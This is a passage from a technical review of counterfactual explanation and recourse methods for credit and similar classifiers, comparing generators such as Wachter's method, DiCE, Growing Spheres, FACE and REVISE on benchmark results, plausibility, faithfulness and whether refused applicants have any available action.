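| Credit | Wachter's method | 0.70 | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| | DiCE | 1.00 | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 |
| Adult | Wachter's method | 0.44 | 3.8 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 8 |
| | DiCE | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.16 | 1.42 | 265 |
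| | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 16.9 | 4.04 | 3.48 | 5.8 |
| Boston Housing | Wachter's method | 0.96 | 10.0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| | DiCE | 1.00 | 11.4 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 241 |
| | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.64 | 1.52 | 5.9 |

Wachter's method often fails, but its successes are close to the input. DiCE and Growing Spheres succeed every time and end up farther away.

These results are roughly what one would expect. Wachter's method searches for a point at the decision boundary and can stop before reaching it, while DiCE searches for points beyond the boundary. Growing Spheres returns only points it has tested on the classifier, but it goes farther than necessary when there are many features.

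On the Credit and Boston Housing datasets, Growing Spheres changed the fewest features but produced the counterfactuals farthest from the original inputs, because its second stage undoes only the small changes.

On Adult it changed almost 17 features, but Ahmed and colleagues count columns after one-hot encoding, of which Adult has 51. A new occupation therefore changes two columns, and each adds 1 to the squared distance. The average distance of 4.04 is about 16 when squared, so nearly all of the 17 changes must be complete switches between 0 and 1, equivalent to about eight new categories. Even so, a counterfactual that replaces someone's occupation, education, marital status and several other things at once is of little use to that person.

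### Results on linear models

The same comparison on a linear model gives Wachter's method a better record:

| Dataset | Wachter's method: validity | Wachter's method: L2 | DiCE: L2 | Growing Spheres: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Credit | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| Adult | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 3.96 |
| Boston Housing | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.20 | 1.69 |

DiCE and Growing Spheres again found a counterfactual for every input. On Adult, DiCE changed half as many columns on the linear model as on the network and stayed much closer to the input, probably because a linear model's slope points the same way everywhere. Growing Spheres doesn't use the slope, and its results on Adult hardly differed between the two models.

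The 0.68 for Wachter's method on Adult is surprising, because a gradient search on a linear model has no local minima to get stuck in. DiCE found a valid counterfactual for each of the same 50 people, so valid counterfactuals did exist. The cause is more likely the implementation, such as a step limit or its handling of categorical columns. Ahmed and colleagues offer no explanation.

The plausibility ranking is much the same on linear models as on networks. On Adult, the distance to the training data was 0.32 for Wachter's method, 0.48 for DiCE and 3.40 for Growing Spheres.

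### Averages that leave out the failures

The distances for Wachter's method look better than they should because the averages cover only its successes. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of all inputs, but their figures don't match it. On the Adult network, the unrounded average is 3.773 changed columns, which is 83 divided by 22, the number of successes. No whole number divided by 50, the number of all inputs, gives that average.

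Suppose one applicant needs a $5,000 raise and another needs $45,000. A generator that solves only the first case averages $5,000, while one that solves both perfectly averages $25,000 and looks five times worse. The people for whom Wachter's method succeeds probably start near the boundary, so it compares less favourably with DiCE and Growing Spheres than the table implies. A fairer comparison would use only the inputs that all three solved.

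Other generators in the benchmark also reached high validity without long distances. APAS, which searches for counterfactuals that remain valid after small changes to the model, succeeded for all 50 people on the Adult network. Its average distance was 0.07, lower than the average for the 22 successes of Wachter's method.

The plausibility column has a similar bias. It favours counterfactuals that barely move, because they stay close to the refused applicant and so to other refused applicants in the training data. The score doesn't depend on which decision those neighbours got. CARLA also includes a similarly named measure that does, which is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours that the model puts in the desired class. On the Adult network, this share is 0.71 for DiCE and 0.30 for Growing Spheres, but only 0.23 for Wachter's method, which comes first in the plausibility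 column.

### Running time

In Ahmed and colleagues' table, Wachter's method takes 8 to 40 seconds on three of the four networks, although they write that it consistently runs in under a second. They also write that DiCE can take hundreds of seconds.

The two statements are consistent because the table gives the total time for all inputs. Per input, Wachter's method takes at most 0.8 seconds, DiCE about 5 to 7 seconds, and Growing Spheres at most 0.13 seconds. DiCE is still by far the slowest, but for a lender that wants to show an applicant her options on a website, a wait of a few seconds is a much smaller obstacle than one of several minutes.

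### Small samples and untuned settings

With 50 inputs, chance alone can shift a validity of 0.44 by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Ahmed and colleagues checked the stability of their results by drawing four new random samples from COMPAS, and they report only minor variance. The four samples do agree with one another, but not with the main results:

| COMPAS, neural network | Main run | Average of four samples | Standard deviation |
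|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method, validity | 0.74 | 0.875 | 0.038 |
| Wachter's method, L2 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DiCE, L2 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| Growing Spheres, L2 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

DiCE's distance in the main run is about 30 standard deviations below the average of the four samples. Different inputs can't plausibly explain that gap, so some setting or version of the code probably changed between the runs. In the main run, DiCE's counterfactuals are about as far from the input as those of Growing Spheres, but in the repeated runs they are almost three times as far away. Wachter's method has higher validity and greater distance in the repeated runs, which is consistent with the extra successes being harder cases.

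Ahmed and colleagues left all 27 generators untuned because a search over settings would have taken too long. Default settings can put a generator at a disadvantage, since DiCE's weights, for example, came from experiments on other models. Pawelczyk and colleagues tuned both DiCE and Growing Spheres. Wachter's method had trouble with networks in both benchmarks, so its competitors' settings can't be the whole reason for its low validity.

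### Asking for five counterfactuals

A separate test in Recourse Bench suits DiCE's purpose better. Ahmed and colleagues requested five counterfactuals for each German Credit input and compared DiCE with three other generators that return sets. CEMSP uses a constraint solver. EMC-COLS tries combinations of changes without gradients and is meant for users whose preferences are unknown. Diverse Dist. starts from training cases that already have the desired decision.

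| Generator | Network: valid share | Network: distance apart | Network: distance from input | Linear: valid share | Linear: distance apart | Linear: distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| EMC-COLS | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| CEMSP | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Diverse Dist. | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.23 | – | – | – |

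All of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, and none was a duplicate. On the network, its sets were the most varied but also the farthest from the input. DiCE's loss is designed to trade closeness to the input for variety.

On the linear model, DiCE made a worse trade-off than EMC-COLS, which returned sets that were more varied and closer to the input, though slightly less often valid. EMC-COLS was also faster, taking 94 seconds in total against DiCE's 341. CEMSP's sets appear even more varied, but the distances cover only valid counterfactuals, and most of CEMSP's were invalid.

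So although DiCE outperformed random restarts and Russell's method in the original experiments, it doesn't outperform every later competitor. The test also doesn't show whether an applicant would prefer closer options or more varied ones. Diverse Dist. offers options that are all close to her present situation but similar to one another, which may suit some people better.

### Did the benchmark run the original methods?

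A benchmark's results apply to a published method only if the benchmark's version behaves like the original. Ahmed and colleagues checked this for every generator by trying to reproduce the main claims of its paper, and counted a figure as reproduced if it was within 15% of the published one.

The test of Wachter's method used a new implementation and a small constructed example, because neither the original code nor the original data was available. The implementation found counterfactuals across the decision boundary with both a plain distance and an L1 distance weighted by median absolute deviation (MAD). As intended, the MAD weighting reduced the change in the more heavily weighted of the two features from 0.238 to 0.003. The law school and diabetes experiments were not repeated.

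They had the original code and data for DiCE, but confirmed only the direction of its results and did not compare any figures with the published ones. On COMPAS, the full method gave more varied counterfactuals than the versions without the diversity term, with a validity of at least 0.965.

Growing Spheres nominally had the worst reproduction results. Only one of its four figures was within 15% of the published value, and that was the classifier's AUC, which doesn't measure Growing Spheres itself. The largest number of changed features differed from the published maximum by 68.5%, far more than the two versions of the original paper differ from each other. By comparison, APAS reproduced 57 of 58 figures.

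These checks support the broad pattern in the results, because that pattern follows from how the searches are designed. They give weaker support for the exact counts of changed features, particularly for Growing Spheres.

### Other comparisons from 2026

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva ran the same three generators on a much larger sample, 3,755 inputs from 21 datasets. They requested one counterfactual per input and checked each result by running the model on it.

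| Generator | Trees: valid | Trees: features changed | Trees: seconds per input | Networks: valid | Networks: features changed | Networks: seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 |

As in the two benchmarks, Wachter's method failed most often. The speed ranking was different, with DiCE now the fastest and Growing Spheres the slowest on networks. For the tree models, at least, "DiCE" was the random sampler, which explains its speed and its short lists of changes. DiCE and Wachter's method also ran once for every possible target class, and the result with the fewest changes was kept, whereas Growing Spheres ran only once.

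The 20 features for Wachter's method are surprising because this version minimises an L1 distance, which should favour few changes. The implementation for trees starts from a data point that already has the desired decision, so nearly every feature differs at first. If the search brings a feature back almost to its original value, the remaining difference still counts as a change. A formal method that removes every unneeded change altered only about two features on average, with a median of one. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva warn against reading their results as a general ranking, partly because Wachter's method isn't designed to minimise the number of changes.

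*ExDBSCAN* (2026), which explains how an algorithm assigns cases to clusters, found DiCE among the slowest methods and Growing Spheres often among the second-fastest, consistent with Recourse Bench's speed results.

Results on DiCE's validity are less consistent. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, found that DiCE produced valid counterfactuals for every input on neural networks. Its changes were larger than those of two older methods on two of three datasets, although the researchers ran the older methods on linear models. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, used DiCE's random sampler and found validity between 93% and 98% on three datasets but only 55% on law school data.

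*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reverses the usual order, with a validity of 33% for DiCE and 98% for Wachter's method, though on only 60 inputs. DiCE still scored well on proximity because the average included its failed counterfactuals, which hardly differed from the input. Failures can therefore make a generator look better whether researchers exclude or include them.

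Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, attribute such unstable rankings to differences in data splits, encodings, constraints and the models being explained. Their benchmark keeps these the same for 14 methods on 18 datasets. Most of the methods that explain single cases reached perfect validity, and DiCE changed the fewest features. But the benchmark omits Growing Spheres, and its main results cover Wachter's method only on tasks that predict a quantity, where there is no yes-or-no decision to reverse.

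## Whether the nearest counterfactual resembles real cases

A classifier assigns a decision to every point in feature space, including combinations of values that nobody in the training data has. It may approve some of these combinations for no good reason, and if they are close to the input, a search for the nearest counterfactual will tend to return one of them.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with three decision trees that decide by majority vote:

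- The first approves salaries above $100,000, and also those from $78,000 to $82,000, because the few people in that range repaid their loans. They all had large savings.
- The second approves balances above $50,000, and also those from $26,000 to $28,000, because the people in that range repaid. They all had high salaries.
- The third approves only salaries above $100,000.

No one in the data was in both of the narrow ranges, but the model approves anyone who is, because the first two trees outvote the third. The applicant, who has a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings, can reach this pocket with $3,000 more in salary and $1,000 more in savings. If she got a raise of $8,000 instead, the model would refuse her again. Her nearest counterfactual outside the pocket requires a raise of just over $25,000.

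A generator that minimises distance will choose the pocket, because its loss doesn't depend on how many real cases a region contains. An exact solver will find even a tiny pocket if it is the nearest region. Good test accuracy doesn't rule out pockets. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) shows two iris flower classifiers, both with 78% accuracy. The first has a small square of one class inside another class's region, and the second assigns a class to a distant corner that contains no data.

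### Testing for a path to the training data

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. The applicant's counterfactual in the pocket is unjustified, because every path out of the pocket passes through points the model would refuse.

With only black-box access, nobody can check a continuous path, so Laugel and colleagues approximate it with a chain of sampled points. All the points must be in the desired class, and each must be less than a distance ε from the next. The test works like this:

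1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example with the desired decision, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it. This example is itself a counterfactual, so there is no need to look for others farther away.
2. Sample many points in the ball, run the model on them and keep those that get the desired decision.
3. Group these points and the training example with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. With the settings used here, two points are in the same cluster if a chain joins them. Points in the training example's cluster are justified.
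4. For the remaining clusters, extend the sampling to the second-nearest training example, then the third, and so on. A cluster that stops growing before it reaches any of them is unjustified.

The researchers set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. If ε is too large, a chain can jump across a thin strip of refusals, and if there are too few points, the test can miss small pockets. The computation grows with the square of the number of points, and the test is meant for data with few features.

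Each input gets two scores. S is 1 if the ball contains any unjustified points and 0 if it doesn't. R is the unjustified share of the sampled points that get the desired decision. These are the averages over the test cases, with ten runs for each:

| Dataset | Classifier | Average S | Average R | Standard deviation of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Random forest | 0.41 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | Random forest | 0.37 | 7.0% | 17.1% |
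| Boston Housing | Random forest | 0.63 | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| Boston Housing | Support vector machine | 0.29 | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Recidivism | Random forest | 0.81 | 26.6% | 30.8% |

Between 29% and 81% of inputs therefore had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The two Boston rows show that the result depends heavily on the classifier. The standard deviations are large because the risk varies widely between inputs. The risk is probably higher for inputs far from the boundary, since the test searches a larger ball around them.

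The iris figures for R are probably fractions printed as percentages, so the average printed as 0.05% would be 5%. Laugel and colleagues' next experiment uses iris inputs with an R of at least 25%, and just one of these among the 150 flowers would raise the average above 0.05%.

Some models can't have pockets. Logistic regression puts all its approvals on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight line between any two of them never crosses it. A classifier that gives each case the decision of its nearest training example has no pockets either, because a straight line from the case to that example never leaves its class. This classifier fits its training data perfectly, so overfitting alone doesn't create pockets. Overfitting may still bring counterfactuals closer. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) predicts that as a model overfits, more of its training cases will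 have a counterfactual within a fixed distance.

### How often generators end in a pocket

In the second experiment, Laugel and colleagues ran three generators on the inputs with an R of at least 25%, then tested each counterfactual for a chain to the training data. HCLS, by Lash and colleagues, looks for the highest probability of the desired class within a maximum distance. LORE looks for the fewest changed features. The third was Growing Spheres. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that were justified:

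| Dataset | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston Housing, support vector machine | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston Housing, random forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Growing Spheres had the lowest share on every dataset, tying with HCLS on two of them. Laugel and colleagues suggest that the other two methods do better because they move farther from the input, which makes them more likely to leave the pockets.

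The results for housing and recidivism are less alarming than the first experiment might suggest. Growing Spheres returned an unjustified counterfactual in only 6% to 16% of cases, even though the test used the inputs most at risk, where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. The search ends in a pocket only if the pocket is nearer than the main region, and random sampling can miss a small one. The experiment didn't include Wachter's method or DiCE.

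A justified counterfactual can still be unlike any real case. Under the lender's original formula, someone with no salary and $45,000 in the bank gets the loan (5 × 45,000 = 225,000), and a straight line through the approved region joins her to every other approved applicant. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues therefore measure closeness to the data separately in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019). They take the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class, and divide it by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, the ratio was 0.82 for Growing Spheres but 12.98 for HCLS, whose counterfactual lay far outside the data. Moving farther from the input can therefore avoid a pocket but still end in an area with no data.

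### FACE: a route through dense data

The simplest repair is to return only real cases. FACE, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), does this, and also looks for a route to the counterfactual that stays among the data:

1. Treat each training case as a point in a network and link those that are close together.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a penalty for low data density at its midpoint.
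3. Remove links that break a rule, such as one that would make a person younger.
4. List the cases that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that have enough data around them.
5. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the cheapest route from the input to a case on the list.

In the experiments, each link's penalty per unit of length was the negative logarithm of the density, which is 0.69 at a density of 0.5 and 4.6 at a density of 0.01. A detour through the denser area can therefore be more than six times as long as a route through the sparser one and still have a lower total penalty.

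FACE can't return a counterfactual in the applicant's pocket, because the pocket contains no training cases. But she may get a more distant counterfactual or none. On a synthetic dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues linked each case to its two, four or ten nearest neighbours, relaxing the limit on a link's length each time. They found no counterfactual with two neighbours, a good one with four and a bad one with ten, so somebody has to choose the number of neighbours and the length limit carefully. FACE also needs the training data whenever it explains a decision, and its answer is another person's record, which a lender may not be allowed to show.

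Poyiadzi and colleagues ran only one other test, on images of digits, where the route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of other 0s. They leave it to later work to establish whether such routes match how cases really change. A chain of different borrowers, each a little richer than the last, is weak evidence that any one borrower could move along it.

### REVISE and C-CHVAE: searching in a compressed space

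A generative model can produce realistic cases that aren't in the training data. REVISE and C-CHVAE both use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a case into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a case. A small change to a code should produce another realistic case, so both methods change the code instead of changing the features directly.

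*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE, which resembles Wachter's method. REVISE starts from an autoencoder's code for the input and adjusts that code along the gradient of a similar loss until the decoded case gets the desired decision. It needs a differentiable classifier and data to train the autoencoder.

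The decoded cases can still be impossible. For one credit card customer, REVISE proposed a most recent bill of 2,060 and a maximum bill over the last six months of 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. The same counterfactual changed seven features. A method for linear models by Ustun and colleagues changed two but raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which Joshi and colleagues consider unrealistic.

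C-CHVAE, described in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019), is closer to Growing Spheres. It samples codes in widening shells around the input's code, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. The autoencoder takes immutable features such as age as given, so the search looks for cases that are realistic for someone of the applicant's age. If the search passes the range of codes found in the training data, the method reports that no counterfactual consistent with the data exists.

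In a synthetic example with three clusters, the classifier approved every point above a certain height. Growing Spheres moved one cluster's points straight up into an empty corner, while most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were inside real clusters. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE scored up to 20 percentage points better than the other methods on an outlier measure.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were also harder to reach. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure difficulty in percentiles, so moving from the 45th to the 65th percentile of savings counts as a shift of 20 points. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE required larger shifts than the other methods, both in total and in the feature that had to change most. On a second credit dataset, its largest shift in any one feature also tended to be bigger than theirs.

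Neither method guarantees a realistic result. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that a search using straight-line distance between codes can leave the area where the data is. The choice of distance matters as much here as in Wachter's method. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that a poor choice can still lead to adversarial changes.

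### Results from 2026

Markou and colleagues compared these repairs with their own generator, FCx, which trains an autoencoder with penalties for outliers and for breaking rules such as "more education requires a higher age". The table gives the average local outlier factor, which is about 1 for a point that is as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and much higher for an isolated point. The FCx results in the table are for the version with rules on pairs of features.

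| Generator | Adult | Law school | Folktables (census) | KDD Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, random sampler | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| FACE | 2.34 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 1.05 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 116.09 |
| C-CHVAE | 16.14 | 34.80 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| FCx | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 6.83 |

DiCE's random sampler has no term for plausibility but scores consistently well, while REVISE and C-CHVAE score very badly on some datasets. This is probably because Markou and colleagues define the neighbours as other counterfactuals instead of training cases. A tight cluster of absurd counterfactuals would score well, and FACE, which returns only real cases, has 80 outliers on Adult. So these figures are poor evidence about which generator's results resemble real people.

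Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce another recent generator, DensityFlow, in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. It uses a learned estimate of density to steer away from sparse areas, because classifiers vary most there, which makes counterfactuals unreliable.

### When a realistic counterfactual hides a fault

The applicant's counterfactual in the pocket accurately describes how the three-tree model behaves. FACE would instead recommend a case outside the pocket, which is also valid but would not reveal that the model approves, without evidence, a narrow band of people. The implausible counterfactual is therefore more useful to a developer or an auditor.

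In 2017, Laugel and colleagues accepted absurd counterfactuals because these describe the classifier. But in 2019 they wrote that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to a doctor, and possibly dangerous. The two positions are compatible if absurd counterfactuals are acceptable when someone is checking a model but not when they are relying on it.

Using a generative model makes the problem worse, because the counterfactual then depends on a second model. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another method produced one that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced one that looked much more like a 7. The classifier gave all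 three a high probability of being a 7, so the realism of REVISE's image came from its autoencoder and is not evidence that the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about the desired class. To measure faithfulness, they start from random points and repeatedly move them towards a higher score for that class, adding noise at each step. They then compute the counterfactual's average distance from the resulting points. Their generator, ECCCo, adds two penalties to Wachter's loss, one for a low class score and one for uncertain predictions.

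The table compares two sets of networks on California housing data, one trained only to classify and the other also trained to generate realistic cases. Lower values are better.

| Generator | Classify only: unfaithfulness | Classify only: implausibility | Also generate: unfaithfulness | Also generate: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
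| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary classifiers, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful and the least plausible. For the networks that can also generate cases, ECCCo and REVISE nearly agree. The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility thus largely disappears when the model has learned what real cases look like. ECCCo and REVISE usually moved farther from the input than Wachter's method did.

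However, this measure of faithfulness is questionable. The score in the lender's original formula rises without limit as salary rises, so the sampled points would drift towards enormous salaries. A counterfactual near the boundary would then count as unfaithful, even though it describes the lender's rule exactly. A classifier only has to separate the classes, and it can do that well without realistically modelling a typical member of each.

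*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that a search confined to realistic images can still exploit small local quirks of the classifier.

### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If the fault is in the model, a better generator can't remove it. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while the network is still learning and compare them with real cases of the desired class. The training lowers the network's score for the counterfactuals and raises it for the real cases, until counterfactuals and real cases become hard to tell apart. It also uses half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples that the network must classify correctly.

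The largest drop in implausibility they report, 90%, was on a synthetic dataset of concentric circles. Measured by average distance to real cases, implausibility fell by 10% to 11% on three real tabular datasets and hardly at all on Adult, possibly because Adult's many categorical features make it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. The method works only for models trained by gradient descent, so it couldn't repair the lender's three trees.

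## Features people cannot change, and people with no available change

If a method chooses counterfactuals by distance alone, the nearest one may be five years younger than the applicant or of another race, because distance does not reflect which changes she can make.

Features that must be whole numbers cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the lender deducts 20,000 points for each open loan, and an applicant with three loans is 25,000 points short. A search over continuous values can return 1.75 loans. Rounding to 2 leaves her 5,000 points short, and rounding to 1 makes her pay off more than she needs to. The sensible advice is to pay off one loan and put $1,000 more in the bank (20,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 25,000), but rounding the number of loans can't produce that combination.

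### Kinds of limit

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, classify the limits on a person's actions. Here x is the current value of a feature and a is the change:

| Limit | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Race | a = 0 |
| One direction only | Holding a doctorate | a ≥ 0 |
| Whole steps | Up to 10 bank accounts | x + a is a whole number from 0 to 10 |
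| Categories | Married or single | Exactly one of the columns is 1 |
| Logical link | Employment and working hours | Without a job, hours are 0 |
| Link in time | Account history and age | Age rises by at least as many years as the history |

A program can check the first three rules one feature at a time. The other three depend on relationships between features, and most generators can't enforce them.

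Some limits on what people can change apply to everyone, and a lender can identify them from a description of its data. Others, such as an employer's freeze on salaries, apply only to some people.

### Searching over actions with an integer program

Ustun and colleagues build such limits into the search itself. Their method is for linear classifiers, where each feature has a fixed weight, and works like this:

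1. For each feature that may change, list the permitted changes, including no change. For the applicant's loans these are 0, −1, −2 and −3, and for her balance they might be steps of $500.
2. Work out the cost of every change on the lists.
3. Have a solver pick exactly one change per feature, so that the total cost is as low as possible and the changes, multiplied by the model's weights, add up to at least the missing points.

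This is an integer program, because each possible change is a yes-or-no choice. The solver either finds the easiest combination of changes or proves that no combination on the lists is enough to change the decision. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. The program excludes immutable features, and a user can add rules such as "change at most one of these features".

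Ustun and colleagues measure cost in population percentiles. Suppose each $1,000 of salary or $500 in the bank moves the applicant up one percentile near her current values. The $25,000 raise is then a shift of 25 percentiles, and the extra $5,000 in the bank is a shift of 10. Unlike a distance in dollars, this cost reflects how many other people have already reached those amounts, but it assumes by default that a percentile is equally hard to gain in every feature.

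For audits, "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" defines the cost of an action as the largest percentile shift in any one feature. A minimum cost of 0.25 means the person can't get approved without moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This measure is easy to interpret but produces poor advice, because changing more features adds nothing to the cost as long as none shifts more than the largest. The applicant's lowest-cost action would be to raise both salary and balance by about 7 percentiles.

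For advice they use the sum over features of

|log((1 − Q(x + a)) / (1 − Q(x)))|

where Q gives a value's percentile as a fraction. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs 0.69, and moving from the 50th to the 55th only 0.11, so gains are harder for people who are already near the top. (The paper omits the absolute value, which would make a rise in income cost less than nothing.)

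To give people a choice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features it has just used. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. For one person whom a credit model refused, it had five items:

- a latest payment of $790 instead of $0
- a payment of $515, and two months with a zero balance in the last six instead of one
- four months with a zero balance
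- a payment of $775, and five months of low spending instead of six
- a payment of $500, two months with a zero balance and five months of low spending

The fourth item is nearly the same as the first. The program rules out only exact repeats of a combination, so it can add a small change to an earlier item and count the result as new.

### Three credit audits

Ustun and colleagues first audited models of 30,000 credit card customers, assuming that people could change only their spending, payments and education. They trained nine logistic regressions with increasingly strong L1 penalties, which push the weights of less useful features to zero. With weak penalties, everyone had recourse. Stronger penalties removed features that people could change, which left some people without recourse and raised the median cost of recourse for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39.

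The penalty hardly affected test error. The most accurate model left some people without recourse, even though other models gave everyone recourse and were almost as accurate. The obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults, since that can change as time passes.

The second audit used the Give Me Some Credit data and two models, one trained on 112,500 people and the other on the same people without the 14,380 under 35. Each model approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A lender that has rarely served young people can therefore make approval much harder for them to obtain, even without a rule against them.

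The audit allowed every feature to change except age and number of dependants, which was too permissive. One flipset for a 28-year-old includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. These limits restrict which features the program may suggest changing, but they don't prevent suggestions that rely on a quirk of the model.

The third audit compared men and women under a model trained on German credit data that excluded gender. The difficulty of getting approved still differed between men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. In one matched pair, both could get approved by getting a telephone and asking for a smaller, shorter loan. The man had to cut his request by 77%, from $15,857 to $3,684, and the woman had to cut hers by 88%, from $7,432 to $912. He would have had 21 months to repay and she seven.

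### When a search finds nothing

The integer program can prove that a person has no available action, but only for a linear model and the changes on its lists. Wachter's method, DiCE and Growing Spheres can't prove this for any model, because their searches can fail even when a counterfactual exists. Gradient descent may have got stuck, DiCE may have reached its step limit, or Growing Spheres may not have sampled the right region. When DiCE's software finds no counterfactuals, it reports this and suggests trying other parameters, so a lender can't tell whether the applicant has no available change or the search missed one.

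A counterfactual that changes someone's race doesn't prove that she has no available change, since an action she could take may lie farther from her current features. Ustun and colleagues make this point about Wachter's method. They also say the method considers only changes observed in the training data, which is true of FACE but not of Wachter's gradient search.

### Listing every point a person can reach

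Recourse verification, a method from Kothari and colleagues, proves that a person has no recourse by checking every action she could take. A solver finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting point to a list, excludes that action and searches for the next, until it proves that none is left. The list is then the person's reachable set. If the model rejects every point in it, no permitted action can change her outcome.

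In their small example, a lender knows only whether an applicant has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model refuses the 42 people for whom both are yes, because 27 of them didn't repay. None of the 42 can change either feature, so the model will always refuse them, including the 15 who did repay.

Reachable sets don't depend on the model, so a lender can build them once and use them to test any number of models, including random forests and neural networks. But the sets can be enormous. To reduce the work, Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that don't affect one another. If someone can reach 10 salaries, 20 balances and 4 loan counts, their program lists those 34 values and combines them into 800 points, instead of running the solver 800 times. If the program still can't finish, it may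 be able to confirm that an action exists, but it can't confirm that there isn't one.

A lender can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without running the model. Suppose that 1,000 people in the data repaid and that 50 of them have feature values the applicant can reach. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50, so she has recourse.

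Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three credit datasets. HELOC contains applications for credit lines secured on a home. The table gives the share of refused people who had no available action:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

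On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally accurate, so by choosing XGBoost a lender could leave nine fewer in every hundred refused applicants with no way to reverse the refusal. On Give Me Some Credit, almost every refused applicant had an available action under the random forest, but it was less accurate than the other two models.

Kothari and colleagues' claim that they imposed only indisputable limits isn't quite right for German Credit, where they treated the size and length of the loan as fixed. Every option that Ustun and colleagues list for their matched pair changes both features. If the limits were all indisputable, these figures would be minimums, since real people face further obstacles.

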